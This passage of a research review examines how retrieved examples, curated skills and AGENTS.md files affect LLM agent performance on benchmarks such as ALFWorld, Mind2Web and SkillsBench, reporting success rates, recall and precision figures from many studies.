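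Matching on the scene can find an example that shows how the current room works. But the objects in view are also surface features, and a kitchen looks much the same whether the agent must heat a potato or chill it.

### How much the choice adds

All three studies include a comparison that isolates part of the search's contribution. Zheng and colleagues also tested on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, where they compared retrieved examples with a fixed set. They retrieved examples by embedding the website's name, its domain and the task description, and they measured the share of individual steps the model got right.

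| Test tasks | Average distance to retrieved examples | GPT-3.5, fixed examples | GPT-3.5, retrieved | CodeLlama-7B, fixed examples | CodeLlama-7B, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on known websites | 17.0 | 29.2 | 30.6 | 24.5 | 26.4 |
| New websites | 24.3 | 22.7 | 24.2 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| New domains | 32.9 | 26.2 | 26.4 | 19.9 | 19.7 |

The gain was one or two points when the database contained similar examples, and it disappeared when even the nearest entries were dissimilar. Zheng and colleagues suggest that examples from unrelated domains may have misled the model.

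Sarch and colleagues found a gain of similar size. On TEACh, a benchmark of household chores with recorded conversations, HELPER completed 13.73 percent of tasks in unfamiliar rooms with retrieved examples and 11.27 percent with a fixed prompt. Other parts of the robot limited both versions. With perfect perception, HELPER's success rate rose to 30.23 percent, a much larger gain than retrieved examples produced.

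Xu and colleagues compared their two-part score, which uses the goal and the scene, with a search on the goal alone. The agent completed 14.11 percent of 85 tasks with the two-part score and 13.10 percent with the goal alone, a difference of about one task. Without retrieval, it completed 7.05 percent. The goal search therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain, and the one-task difference is too small to show whether the scene helped.

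These gains are small because the fixed prompts already contained worked examples showing the format and general approach, so similarity search could add only what is specific to the task. All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from better-chosen examples.

### Training the search on results

Similarity is only a proxy for whether an example helps. In *InstructRAG*, Wang, Teo and colleagues (2025) instead trained the selection step on the outcome, and they did not use whole stored runs as the unit of retrieval.

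One of their test sets is HotpotQA, whose questions need several lookups, such as whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The stored run for this question searches for Derrickson, looks up "nationality", searches for Wood, and looks up "nationality" again. A program adds these instructions to a graph one by one. If an instruction's cosine similarity to one already in the graph is at least 0.4, it joins that instruction's node. Otherwise it starts a new node. "Look up nationality" and "look up birthplace" can end up in the same node, so a path can enter the node from one stored run and leave it along another. The agent can then read a sequence of steps that no stored run contains, such as one for comparing two directors' birthplaces.

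A small neural network moves through this graph and decides at each node whether to include it, until it has three candidate paths. A second model picks one of them for the prompt. Both learn from the quality of the language model's final answer with a given path, so they can learn to avoid a path that has similar wording but leads to bad answers.

The comparison system, RAP, retrieves past runs by similarity. On the 134 unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, trained selection completed 109 to RAP's 97 with DeepSeek-V2 and 97 to RAP's 86 with GLM-4, but only 78 to RAP's 76 with GPT-4o mini. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V2, trained selection scored 37.17 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 29.82 for RAP. When half of the stored runs were failures, its score fell to 33.04 and RAP's fell to 21.72.

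Wang and colleagues credit the graph with much of the gain, since the score fell to 32.87 when they removed it. But another of their tests suggests that more of the gain came from the trained selection. With the threshold at 1.0, only identical instructions share a node, and the score was still 35.93. Merging instructions that are similar but not identical therefore added little more than one point. The approach also needs about 24 hours of training and another 27 minutes to adapt to each new kind of task, while a plain similarity search needs neither.

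### Same object or same procedure

The invented mug example assumes that embeddings favor the object over the procedure. Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested this on real embeddings in *Retrieved but not ranked*, searching a database of 336 ALFWorld trajectories with 118 task instructions. They treated two tasks as having the same procedure if they shared one of ALFWorld's six task types. They labeled every trajectory by type, so they knew exactly how often a random pick would have the right type.

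They tried three embedding models. Qwen3-Embedding-8B and Google's gemini-embedding-001 are large models that companies offer for practical use. MiniLM is much smaller and older, and P-RAG uses a model from the same family. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the top-ranked trajectory counted as a hit, under three definitions of a hit.

| What counts as a hit | Random pick | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
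|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure, any object | 16.9 | 75.4 | 74.6 | 50.0 |
| Same procedure, different object | 15.3 | 17.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| Same procedure, different object and different receptacle | 14.1 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

The receptacle is the place where the object ends up, such as a shelf. With the Qwen model, the first trajectory showed the right procedure for 89 of the 118 instructions, but 68 of those 89 also involved the same object. Rashid and Kellis conclude that the search follows literal words and not the structure of the task. A search that ignored structure would score about as well as a random pick, and these searches scored worse once both the object and the receptacle had to differ.

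That conclusion holds for the top-ranked result, but the drop in scores overstates the harm to an agent. The researchers kept all 336 trajectories in the database and changed only which ones counted as correct matches. For the task of placing a remote control on the sofa, a trajectory that puts a remote control in an armchair is a miss under the stricter definitions, though it would be an excellent example. Same-object trajectories ranked first and pushed the others down, which alone can produce scores below chance. A more realistic test would delete the same-object trajectories and search again, since an agent needs to generalize across objects mainly when the database has no examples with its own object.

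The first row matters most for an agent that can use any example with the right procedure. Even the best model retrieved a trajectory with the wrong procedure for about one instruction in four.

The search may have done worse because it compared an instruction alone with stored text that held an instruction followed by the whole sequence of observations and actions. A long trajectory names its objects many times. Zhou and colleagues compare one instruction with another, and the percentages might differ for a database built that way. Phrasing also mattered. With the Qwen model and the different-object definition, the search scored 21.8 percent on 78 instructions in ALFWorld's standard wording and 10 percent on 40 that came mostly from human paraphrases.

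### A second look at the candidates

A developer can keep the fast search and add a slower check, known as reranking. The search returns, say, ten candidates, and another program puts them in a better order. Rashid and Kellis measure it by the share of the recoverable gap that it closes:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{first-place hits after}-\text{first-place hits before}}{\text{top-ten hits before}-\text{first-place hits before}}$$

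A reranker can't retrieve an entry that the first search left out of the top ten, so the formula doesn't penalize it for those.

They first tried a reranker that scores candidates by shared words, spelling and length, not meaning. They expected it to do harm, but it closed 26 to 36 percent of the gap under the different-object definition, depending on the embedding model. On the 40 instructions they checked, most of the benefit came from the verbs. In ALFWorld, verbs such as "heat", "cool" and "clean" nearly identify the task type, and a program that counts only verbs isn't affected by objects such as mugs. Part of the reranker's advantage may also come from comparing the new instruction with only the stored instruction, without the long action sequence.

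Language models did better, closing 43 to 76 percent of the gap. The researchers showed the ten candidates separately to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and told each model to ignore objects and choose the trajectory with the same procedure.

Their remaining errors were mostly harmless. Between 72 and 88 percent were trajectories with the right procedure and the same object, which the scoring rejected although the prompt had never asked for a different object. If those count as correct, the paper's figures imply that the first example had the right procedure for 91 to 94 percent of instructions with the two large embedding models, up from about 75 percent, and for 83 to 85 percent with MiniLM, up from 50 percent. One additional model call thus removed most of the wrong-procedure matches, at least in an environment with only six procedures.

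The size of the benefit doesn't carry over to other material. In a second experiment, Rashid and Kellis searched 117,088 competition mathematics problems for differently worded equivalents of a given problem. For each query, the collection also contained decoys that looked similar but were mathematically different. In one case, the top result was identical to the original problem except that a "less than" sign had been changed to "greater than". It had a similarity of 0.860, while a true equivalent with the variable renamed scored 0.821 and came fourth.

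When the rewording was heavy, neither embedding model ranked the right problem first in 500 attempts. The Gemini model ranked it in the top ten 55 percent of the time and the Qwen model 21 percent. The word-overlap reranker worsened the results or left them unchanged, because the decoys share more words with the query than the right answer does. The language models closed between 5 and 63 percent of the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best of the three on lightly reworded problems and the worst on heavily reworded ones, while GLM-5.2 was the best on ALFWorld. A developer who wants to use a reranker therefore has to test it on the database it will be used with.

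### Better retrieval, same accuracy

Finding the right entry matters only if the model can use it. Rashid and Kellis tested one model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, on 210 of the mathematics problems with no extra material, with an unrelated problem that looked similar, and with an equivalent problem and its full solution. The third condition is about as good as retrieval can be.

Accuracy was between 67 and 70 percent in all three conditions. Without extra material, the model solved 146 problems and failed 64. When given the equivalent problem and solution, it solved 10 of those 64 but failed 13 of the 146. When given the misleading problem, it solved 8 of the 64 but failed 11 of the 146. Both are net losses of three problems, which is well within chance.

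The model's failures had little to do with missing knowledge. Each answer was limited to 32,768 tokens, and about 31 percent of answers hit the limit before they were complete. On the 127 problems where the model finished in every condition, it was right at least 97 percent of the time with or without help. In terms of the net-gain formula, almost all the failures were of a kind that examples did not reliably fix, and there were many successes that examples could turn into failures.

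Rashid and Kellis tested one model on one kind of problem, and they don't claim that their result applies more widely. By contrast, the small model that Ferraz and colleagues tested on ALFWorld had many failures that an example could fix.

### Searching a library of skills

An ALFWorld database has a few hundred entries of six kinds, while a public library of skills may have tens of thousands on a wide range of subjects. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 34,198 skills from open-source repositories. They added the expert-written skills from SkillsBench so that each task had known right answers, and measured recall, the share of a task's expert-written skills that appear among the first results.

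They compared a one-shot search, which uses the task description as the query, with searches run by an agent, Claude Opus 4.6. The agent writes its own queries, reads the results, searches again if they look wrong, and selects a final set of examples. Its search tool matches keywords, embeddings or both.

| Search | Recall in top 3 (%) | Recall in top 5 (%) | Recall in top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
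| One-shot, embeddings | 38.1 | 47.0 | 52.3 |
| Agent, keywords only | 24.1 | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| Agent, embeddings only | 56.8 | 63.1 | 66.5 |
| Agent, both, names and descriptions | 57.7 | 63.5 | 66.7 |
| Agent, both, including the full text of skills | 57.3 | 65.5 | 68.3 |

With the same embeddings, letting the agent run the search raised recall in the top three by almost 19 points. A task description often covers several needs. One SkillsBench task is to find which monitoring stations had flooding, and its three skills cover downloading water levels, finding flood thresholds and counting the days. A single query has to match all three, while an agent can search for each in turn. Keyword search did worst even when an agent wrote the queries. Counting shared words worked on ALFWorld because its tasks reuse a small vocabulary, but skill authors each choose their own terms.

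Even the best method missed about a third of the right skills in its first ten results. Recall somewhat understates the search's quality because it doesn't count different skills that would have worked as well. Liu and colleagues also had agents attempt the tasks with this library, and the agents' success rates fell as the setting became more realistic.

Library size is only part of the difficulty. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built small pools of 5 to 100 skills, each containing the right skills for a SkillsBench task plus distractors. The distractors were random skills, skills with embeddings close to the right ones, or skills with distant embeddings. An embedding search ranked skills by how closely their descriptions matched the task. In a separate test, agents chose the skills they would use but did not do the task. The table gives precision, which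 for the search is the share of top-ranked skills that were right, and for the agents is the average share of chosen skills that were right.

| Distractors | Search, pool of 5 (%) | Search, pool of 100 (%) | Agents, pool of 5 (%) | Agents, pool of 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.7 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 69.8 |
| Similar | 70.5 | 53.4 | 53.1 | 43.7 |
| Dissimilar | 96.6 | 93.2 | 78.9 | 77.8 |

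A pool of five with similar distractors was harder to search than a pool of 100 with random ones. The test design explains part of this, because the same embedding model chose the similar distractors and then ranked them, so they were the ones it was likely to confuse with the right skill. But the agents read the descriptions without using embeddings, and they also scored about 25 points lower with similar distractors. Adding a fifth version of a skill the library already covers therefore harms search more than adding skills on unrelated subjects, which is fairly safe.

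In a third test, Jiang and colleagues gave agents the whole pool and let them do the tasks. As the pools grew from 5 to 100 skills, the share of opened skills that were the right ones fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent, averaged over two agents. The agents still opened most of the right skills, but they opened many others too. The success rate hardly changed, at 36.4 percent with the smallest pools and 39.3 percent with the largest. Jiang and colleagues suggest that related skills can give partial help even when they aren't the right ones. The skills may also have contributed little at any pool size, which this test can't rule out because it had no run without skills.

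## What curated procedures add for weaker and stronger models

For a fair test of a skill's value, someone who knows the work has to write the instructions, and the agent has to get the right files without searching for them or sorting them from distractors. SkillsBench comes close to this. Every skill in a task's folder is relevant to the task, but the agent at first sees only the files' names and descriptions and has to decide whether to open them.

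### How SkillsBench measures the gain

Li and colleagues received 400 candidate tasks from 142 contributors and kept 87. A run passes only if every check in the task's test program succeeds. They tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that feeds the model its instructions and carries out its actions. They did runs with and without the expert-written folder, and in a third condition they had three of the configurations write their own skills first.

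*SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports results from the benchmark's first version, which appeared in February 2026. In that version, expert-written skills raised the average success rate by 16.2 points and self-written ones lowered it by 1.3. In the current version, expert-written skills raise it from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, a gain of 16.6 points. The table sorts configurations by their success rate without skills. The harness is OpenHands, an open-source program, unless the table names another.

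| Model | No skills (%) | Expert-written skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8 | 66.5 | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.7 | 54.1 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 60.8 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8 | 52.8 | 19.0 |
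| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5 | 47.2 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 29.7 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5 | 44.7 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9 | 50.1 | 23.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.8 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 |

Every configuration improved with skills. MiniMax M2.7 with skills did slightly better than GLM 5.1 without them, so skills can make up for some of the difference between models. All three models that Li and colleagues tested in two harnesses gained more in their own developer's harness than in OpenHands, and for Claude Opus 4.7 the difference was 7 points.

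By subject, the gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and media production (24.1, based on only five tasks) and smallest in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training data, which cover software and mathematics well and specialist procedures poorly.

In OpenHands, adding skills cut the average cost of a run from $10.99 to $6.37 with Claude Opus 4.7 but raised it from $0.84 to $1.88 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

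### How much of the answer a skill contains

In the task about flooding at monitoring stations, the skills name the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, the US Geological Survey's standard statistical method, and give the function calls that apply it. Agents without the skills tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong distribution, and 1.9 percent of their runs passed, compared with 68.5 percent with the skills. This can fairly be called expertise because a hydrologist would know the method, though an obvious objection is that good enough instructions amount to the solution.

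Other skills are closer to an answer key. Li and colleagues found that the skills for the ten tasks that gained most, by 67 points on average, tended to include ready-made scripts with tuned default values, the exact file format that the test program inspects, or a property that it checks. The benchmark's rules forbid file names, constants and commands taken from the task, and an automated audit looks for them. But a skill can obey these rules and still reveal which of two reasonable interpretations the test program will accept. In one task, the agent calculates a mass from a 3D scan, and the expert-written skill warns against assuming that the coordinates are in millimeters. An agent that wrote its own skill made that assumption and got a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. Ten days after those runs, the maintainers changed the test program to accept the millimeter interpretation as well.

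The choice of tasks also favors skills. Contributors had to confirm that their task was much easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also picked high-quality skills, which averaged 10.1 out of 12 on their rubric, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. They call the result an optimistic scenario, and the gain would probably be smaller than 16.6 points on an average professional task.

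### Tasks that got worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, the success rate was lower with skills. The largest drops were 7.4 points each, on one task about sequencing exams and another about detecting data theft with the network monitor Suricata. Each task's rate comes from 54 runs per condition, so 7.4 points is a difference of four runs, which chance could easily produce. The average over 18 configurations can also hide more serious harm to a few of them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the same 87 tasks in nine configurations. On 32 tasks, the same skills helped some configurations and hurt others. Some of these differences must also be due to chance, but they also found runs in which the recommended procedure hindered the agent because it struggled to carry the procedure out.

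Li and colleagues compared the records of runs with and without skills and found three recurring problems. In a task on adaptive cruise control, the skill led agents into an elaborate optimization when a simpler method would have worked. In the exam task, a generic recipe replaced the direct programming the model would otherwise have used. In the Suricata task, the skill required a fragile tool that agents couldn't debug. They attribute all three problems to skills that prescribe one correct method without saying when it applies or what to do if it fails. Such skills are most likely to hurt a model that already has a working method, since it could have succeeded without them.

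Long skills helped less than short ones, with a gain of 0.7 points on the five tasks with the longest documentation and 19.0 on the tasks with the shortest. Those are different tasks, so length may not be the cause. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested layout separately by rewriting the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks in two forms with the same content, a single long file and a short main file that pointed to supporting files. Agents opened 3.85 files per run with the divided form and 1.18 with the single file, and 17 more of the 410 runs passed with the divided form, about 4 points. The divided form helped less when success depended on exact output conventions or numerical thresholds. An agent may miss the required format if it never opens the supporting file that contains it.

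### What a skill changes during a run

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang and colleagues collected an agent's earlier runs on a task and had a model turn them into a skill and a cleaned-up record of the steps. They then compared runs of the same task with the skill, with the record and with neither. Across 528 such comparisons, the agents succeeded 61.9 percent of the time with the skill, 59.1 percent with neither and 55.9 percent with the record.

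The average gain from skills is under 3 points because many of them were made from poor material. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4 percent of the time without skills. Skills made from five successful runs raised this to 75.5 percent, and skills made from five failed runs lowered it to 51.6 percent.

A language model then labeled how each skill had affected its run. In 65.7 percent of cases the skill supplied a workable procedure, such as an order of steps or a final check, and in only 4.5 percent it supplied a fact the agent lacked. Jiang and colleagues conclude that skills mainly steady the agent's actions. That fits their material, but skills made from an agent's own runs probably contain little that the agent couldn't find out for itself. The flood skills do contain knowledge of that kind, and SkillsBench shows much larger gains.

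Skills also changed how the agent failed. Failures in setting up the software environment fell from 5.3 to 0.2 percent of runs, and output in the wrong format fell from 7.4 to 3.2 percent. Faulty algorithms (8.3 to 7.4 percent) and judging a result without running it (12.5 to 11.7 percent) hardly declined. Misapplied or ignored guidance became more common, rising from 0.8 percent of runs without help to 10.0 percent of runs with a skill.

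### Skills written or improved by a model

When agents in SkillsBench wrote their own skills before attempting the task, they did worse than with no skills. The success rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its developer's harness. The same three configurations gained 18.2 to 24.8 points from expert-written skills.

Bad content explains only part of the drop. Claude wrote the skill and solved the task in the same run, and on one task the writing used up the time. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, ten of the twelve runs that Li and colleagues audited show no sign that the agent read the skill. A skill the agent didn't read can't have lowered its success rate, so something else in the setup must explain much of the drop for those two models, and the audit doesn't identify it.

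A model can write better skills if it tests them. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that improves one skill at a time. It reads the records of failed runs, drafts one or two revisions, tries them out and submits them to a separate reviewer, stopping after at most four drafts per skill. The agent had first used the same method to improve its own written instructions for this job. In October 2026, Tao and colleagues tested it on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna in Codex. The success rate was 45.5 percent without skills, 56.4 percent with human-written skills and 60.7 percent with the optimized ones. Skills optimized with the agent's original instructions reached 55.9 percent, about the same as the human-written ones.

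The totals hide large differences between subjects. The table shows the gain over no skills, in points.

| Subject | Human-written, 18 configurations (Li and colleagues) | Human-written, GPT-6 Luna (Tao and colleagues) | Optimized, GPT-6 Luna (Tao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 13.3 | 28.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
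| Industrial systems | 15.7 | 18.2 | 23.7 |
| Finance | 14.2 | 8.9 | −2.2 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 7.1 | 25.7 |
| Mathematics | 9.7 | 4.0 | 56.0 |
| All | 16.6 | 10.9 | 15.2 |

Human-written skills were better in natural science, cybersecurity and finance. Optimized skills were better in software, media, industrial systems and mathematics, though Tao and colleagues had only five mathematics tasks. One explanation is that an optimizer can find things that show up in trial runs, such as a bug or a faster solver, but has trouble finding out which method is standard in a profession. The optimizer also uses scores to adjust each skill to a single task, so it may fit the skill to the test program as well as to the task. Optimizing each skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens, which is worthwhile only if agents will use the skill many times.

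### Whether stronger models gain less

By the formula for net gain, a strong model has less room to improve, because it has fewer failures for a skill to rescue. A strong model may still fail many tasks, making the share of failures, $1-s$, high. The rescue rate $r$ is still low if the skill doesn't address the reasons for those failures. A weak model can also have a low $r$ because it can't follow the skill's instructions.

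Across the 18 configurations in SkillsBench, the correlation between the success rate without skills and the gain from adding them is about zero. The six configurations with the highest success rates without skills gained 13.4 points on average, the middle six 19.2 and the lowest six 17.2. Room for improvement can't explain the differences near the top, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in Codex started within about a point of each other, but one gained 8.4 points and the other 19.7. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the weakest configurations, opened a skill in only 46 percent of its runs, while GPT-5.5 in Codex did so in 99 percent.

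Other studies did find smaller gains for stronger models. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a memory of past runs and of skills that a model had extracted from them. The memory raised GPT-4o-mini's average score over five kinds of task from 28.8 to 44.1, and that of the stronger DeepSeek-V3.2 from 41.1 to 48.0. On web browsing, the weaker model rose from 14.7 to 41.2, but DeepSeek fell from 48.1 to 34.1. DeepSeek had plenty of room to improve there, so the examples must have spoiled runs that it would otherwise have completed. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), on investment management, curated skills added 0.405 to the score of GPT-4.1 but only 0.091 to that of the newer GPT-5.4. The weakest models didn't always benefit, though. Phi-4, a small model, ran out of turns on nearly every task before it could use the skills.

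The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) collects several reports of larger relative gains for weaker models but treats this as a hypothesis, because the studies use different harnesses and define gains differently. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports no reliable effect for small, frontier or reasoning models, though a model wrote the skills in that study.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, found the reverse, with stronger models gaining more, but only on a selected subset of tasks. They gave seven models human-written skills on 607 tasks. Every model gained a little, with no clear pattern by strength. They then selected 103 tasks on which skills helped stronger models by at least 10 points and by at least 10 points more than they helped weak ones. On those tasks, the two frontier models gained 29.2 points and the three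 weak models gained 1.2. Because the selection guarantees a gap of that kind, these results don't measure how common it is.

The selected tasks still help explain why weak models fail. In 86 percent of their failed runs, the agent broke a rule written in the skill. Some agents tried to call a file format such as xlsx as though it were a tool, and others mistook an example in the skill for the task itself. The weak models' average score rose from 0.294 to 0.387 when a stronger model, Kimi-K3, rewrote the skills with these failures in mind, but fell to 0.271 when the weak models did the rewriting.

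*SkillDuet* (2026) gives the cleanest comparison because only the model's training changes. It trained a model on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning for 150 steps and, at every step, also ran the model with a fixed set of skills extracted from its own runs before training. The skills added 27.0 points on average over the first 50 steps and 9.6 over the next 50, then subtracted 2.0 over the last 50. Training had apparently taught the model most of what the skills contained. A lack of room for improvement could shrink the gain to zero but couldn't make it negative, though a 2-point drop is small.

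*SkillCenter* (2026) controls for the effect of extra text, which SkillsBench does not. Agents attempted tasks with no skills, with skills from a keyword search, and with three irrelevant skills of similar length. The retrieved skills never beat the irrelevant ones. In a separate test, agents received the one skill each task required, and it was decisive only where the model lacked the knowledge.

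GPT-6 Luna is the newest model in these tests. Human-written skills raised its success rate by 10.9 points, compared with 19.7 for GPT-5.5 in the same harness from nearly the same starting point. GPT-6 Luna may have needed the skills less, but Tao and colleagues used fewer tasks and counted a run as passed if it earned any credit. They also found that GPT-5.6 Luna reached 61.2 percent with the human-written skills, compared with 56.4 percent for GPT-6 Luna, so a later release isn't necessarily a stronger model on these tasks. A gain of 10.9 points is still substantial for a model that fails more than half of the tasks without skills.

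### Instructions for coding agents

It is harder for skills to help coding agents, because models already know programming well and can read the project they are working on. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) pairs 98 public software engineering skills with real GitHub projects, each fixed at one version. Only a few skills helped, by up to 17.7 points, because they supplied steps the agent would have left out. Others did harm, by up to 17.0 points, because the agent copied the skill's template instead of following the task's explicit instructions.

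More than 60,000 open-source projects also contain a file, often named AGENTS.md, that describes the project to coding agents, including its build and test commands and style rules. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) compares agents given no such file, one written by a model, and one written by the project's developers. The model-written files don't improve performance, so the paper recommends leaving them out, contrary to the advice of companies that sell coding agents.

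*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) tests real AGENTS.md files on three Python projects and finds no gain in correctness. The test was small and could rule out only gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the file did reduce how often agents needlessly ran a project's entire test suite, which saves time and money.

The savings can be much larger when an agent would otherwise have to read the whole project. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tested agents on one task for each of ten software projects and scored the results with a hidden rubric. Agents averaged 5.88 with neither the source code nor a skill, 8.64 with the source code, and 8.68 with only a skill that described the project. The skill thus contained little that agents couldn't have learned from the code, but they used about 52,000 tokens with the skill, compared with about 273,000 with the code.

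## Tasks that the database does not cover

Most tests of skills give the agent instructions written specifically for the task or project it is working on. In ordinary use, a database often has no entry for the task. A top-$k$ search still returns the $k$ nearest entries, however distant, so unless a developer sets a minimum similarity, the agent receives examples that may not apply.

### Three meanings of "unseen"

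Researchers use "unseen" for three kinds of task. Suppose a database contains only cleaning tasks from ALFWorld, such as washing a mug and putting it on a shelf. Washing a plate and putting it in a cabinet in another kitchen is a new instance of a stored type, and the agent can follow a stored run with the objects and places changed. Heating a potato is a new type of task in the same environment. The rooms and commands are familiar, but no stored run uses the microwave. Fixing a bug in a computer program belongs to a new domain, where even the commands are different.

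Standard test sets mostly contain new instances of task types that also appear in the training set. The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld test sets draw on the same groups of tasks as their training sets, so an agent whose database holds the training tasks has examples of every type in the test. *HIPLAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls ALFWorld's usual 134 test tasks "out-of-distribution", which can obscure this overlap because the term normally means that the test differs in kind from the training data.

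The official ALFWorld test split leaves little room for improvement. A 7-billion-parameter model that Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned on the training tasks completed 94.1 percent of the test tasks, compared with 89.6 percent for a hand-written expert program. Unlike most common benchmarks, Mind2Web has separate tests on new websites and new domains.

### A new type of task in the same environment

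Ferraz and colleagues test the second meaning by splitting tasks into easier and harder types. In ALFWorld, the easier tasks are simple placement, cleaning, and examining an object under a lamp, and the harder ones are heating, cooling, and placing two objects. In ScienceWorld, the easier tasks include boiling water and finding a plant, and the harder ones include mixing chemicals and testing conductivity. They built one database from the easier group's training runs, one from the harder group's, and one from both. A database is matched if its runs come from the same group as the test tasks and mismatched if they come from the other group.

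The table shows how often Ministral 3-8B, with frozen parameters, completed the harder tasks, averaged over three runs. The search ran once, at the start of each task. Without retrieval, the model completed 0 percent of the harder tasks in ALFWorld and 5.1 percent in ScienceWorld.

| Database | ALFWorld, 1 example (%) | ALFWorld, 2 examples (%) | ALFWorld, 4 examples (%) | ScienceWorld, 1 example (%) | ScienceWorld, 2 examples (%) |
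|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks (mismatched) | 5.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 12.2 |
| Harder tasks (matched) | 33.9 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| Both | 33.9 | 48.1 | 65.0 | 17.7 | 21.9 |

In ALFWorld, covering the right type of task mattered far more than the quality of the stored runs. With four examples, the agent succeeded in 115 of 183 runs when the database was matched and in 13 when it was mismatched. The matched database held 1,805 runs, of which 62.2 percent were successful, while the mismatched one held 1,748, of which 97.5 percent were successful. The prompt tells the model which examples failed.

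A few runs of the right task type provide most of the gain from a full matched database. In a separate experiment with two examples per task, Ferraz and colleagues cut the matched ALFWorld database to five runs for each of the three harder types. The model completed 36.1 percent of the harder tasks with these 15 runs, compared with 44.3 percent with all 1,805 and 8.7 percent with the mismatched database. A developer with a limited budget is better off recording a few runs of every type than hundreds of runs of the most common ones.

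Adding the easier runs to the matched database did no harm either. This search compares task descriptions, and on ALFWorld it evidently found runs of the right type in the combined database.

The advantage of matching was much smaller in ScienceWorld, about 3 points with two examples. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that the harder ScienceWorld runs may contain more failures, take longer, or be less reusable. Failures can't explain the difference, because 99.0 percent of those runs were successful, a higher share than for the easier runs. An example of a long experiment with particular substances probably transfers less well to the next task than an example of using a microwave does.

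### What a mismatched example supplies

A past run of a different type of task shows the agent the format of commands and part of the procedure. For example, cleaning a mug and heating a mug have the same outline: find the object, take it to an appliance, issue one command there, and put the object where it belongs. Even so, Ministral rarely turned a cleaning example into a heating plan, so the format and a similar outline accounted for at most 11 points of its gain on the harder ALFWorld tasks.

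The benefit from the same material varied by model. Qwen 2.5-7B completed 23.0 percent of the harder ALFWorld tasks without retrieval, 54.1 percent with two mismatched examples and 42.6 percent with four. Ferraz and colleagues suspect that this model saw ALFWorld tasks in its original training, because a closely related Qwen model completed only 3.3 percent without retrieval. If they are right, Qwen 2.5-7B had already learned the steps for tasks such as heating a potato, and any example could prompt it to use what it had learned. A model that hasn't learned the steps has to get them from an example of the right type.

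Mismatched examples can also do harm. Llama 3.1 8B completed 9.4 percent of the 64 harder ScienceWorld tasks without retrieval, but 1.6, 4.7 and 0 percent with one, two and four mismatched examples. The sample is small, with six successes without retrieval and at most three with it, but all three results were lower. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that retrieval improved results in all scenarios, but their Llama results contradict this.

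The format of an example can matter as much as its content. Qwen 2.5-7B completed 83.6 percent of all ALFWorld tasks when it was given four examples formatted as a structured list of messages. It completed 1.5 percent when the examples were rewritten as plain text, compared with 29.9 percent when it had no examples. Ministral's completion rate fell less with plain text, from 64.2 to 48.5 percent.

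### How many examples to retrieve, and when

With the combined database, Ministral completed 39.3 percent of all ALFWorld tasks with one example, 51.0 percent with two and 64.2 percent with four. In ScienceWorld, it went from 26.6 percent with one example to 34.7 percent with two and 33.6 percent with four. More examples of the wrong type barely helped on the harder ALFWorld tasks (first row of the table). Ferraz and colleagues used two examples in their later experiments because the cost of a run grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

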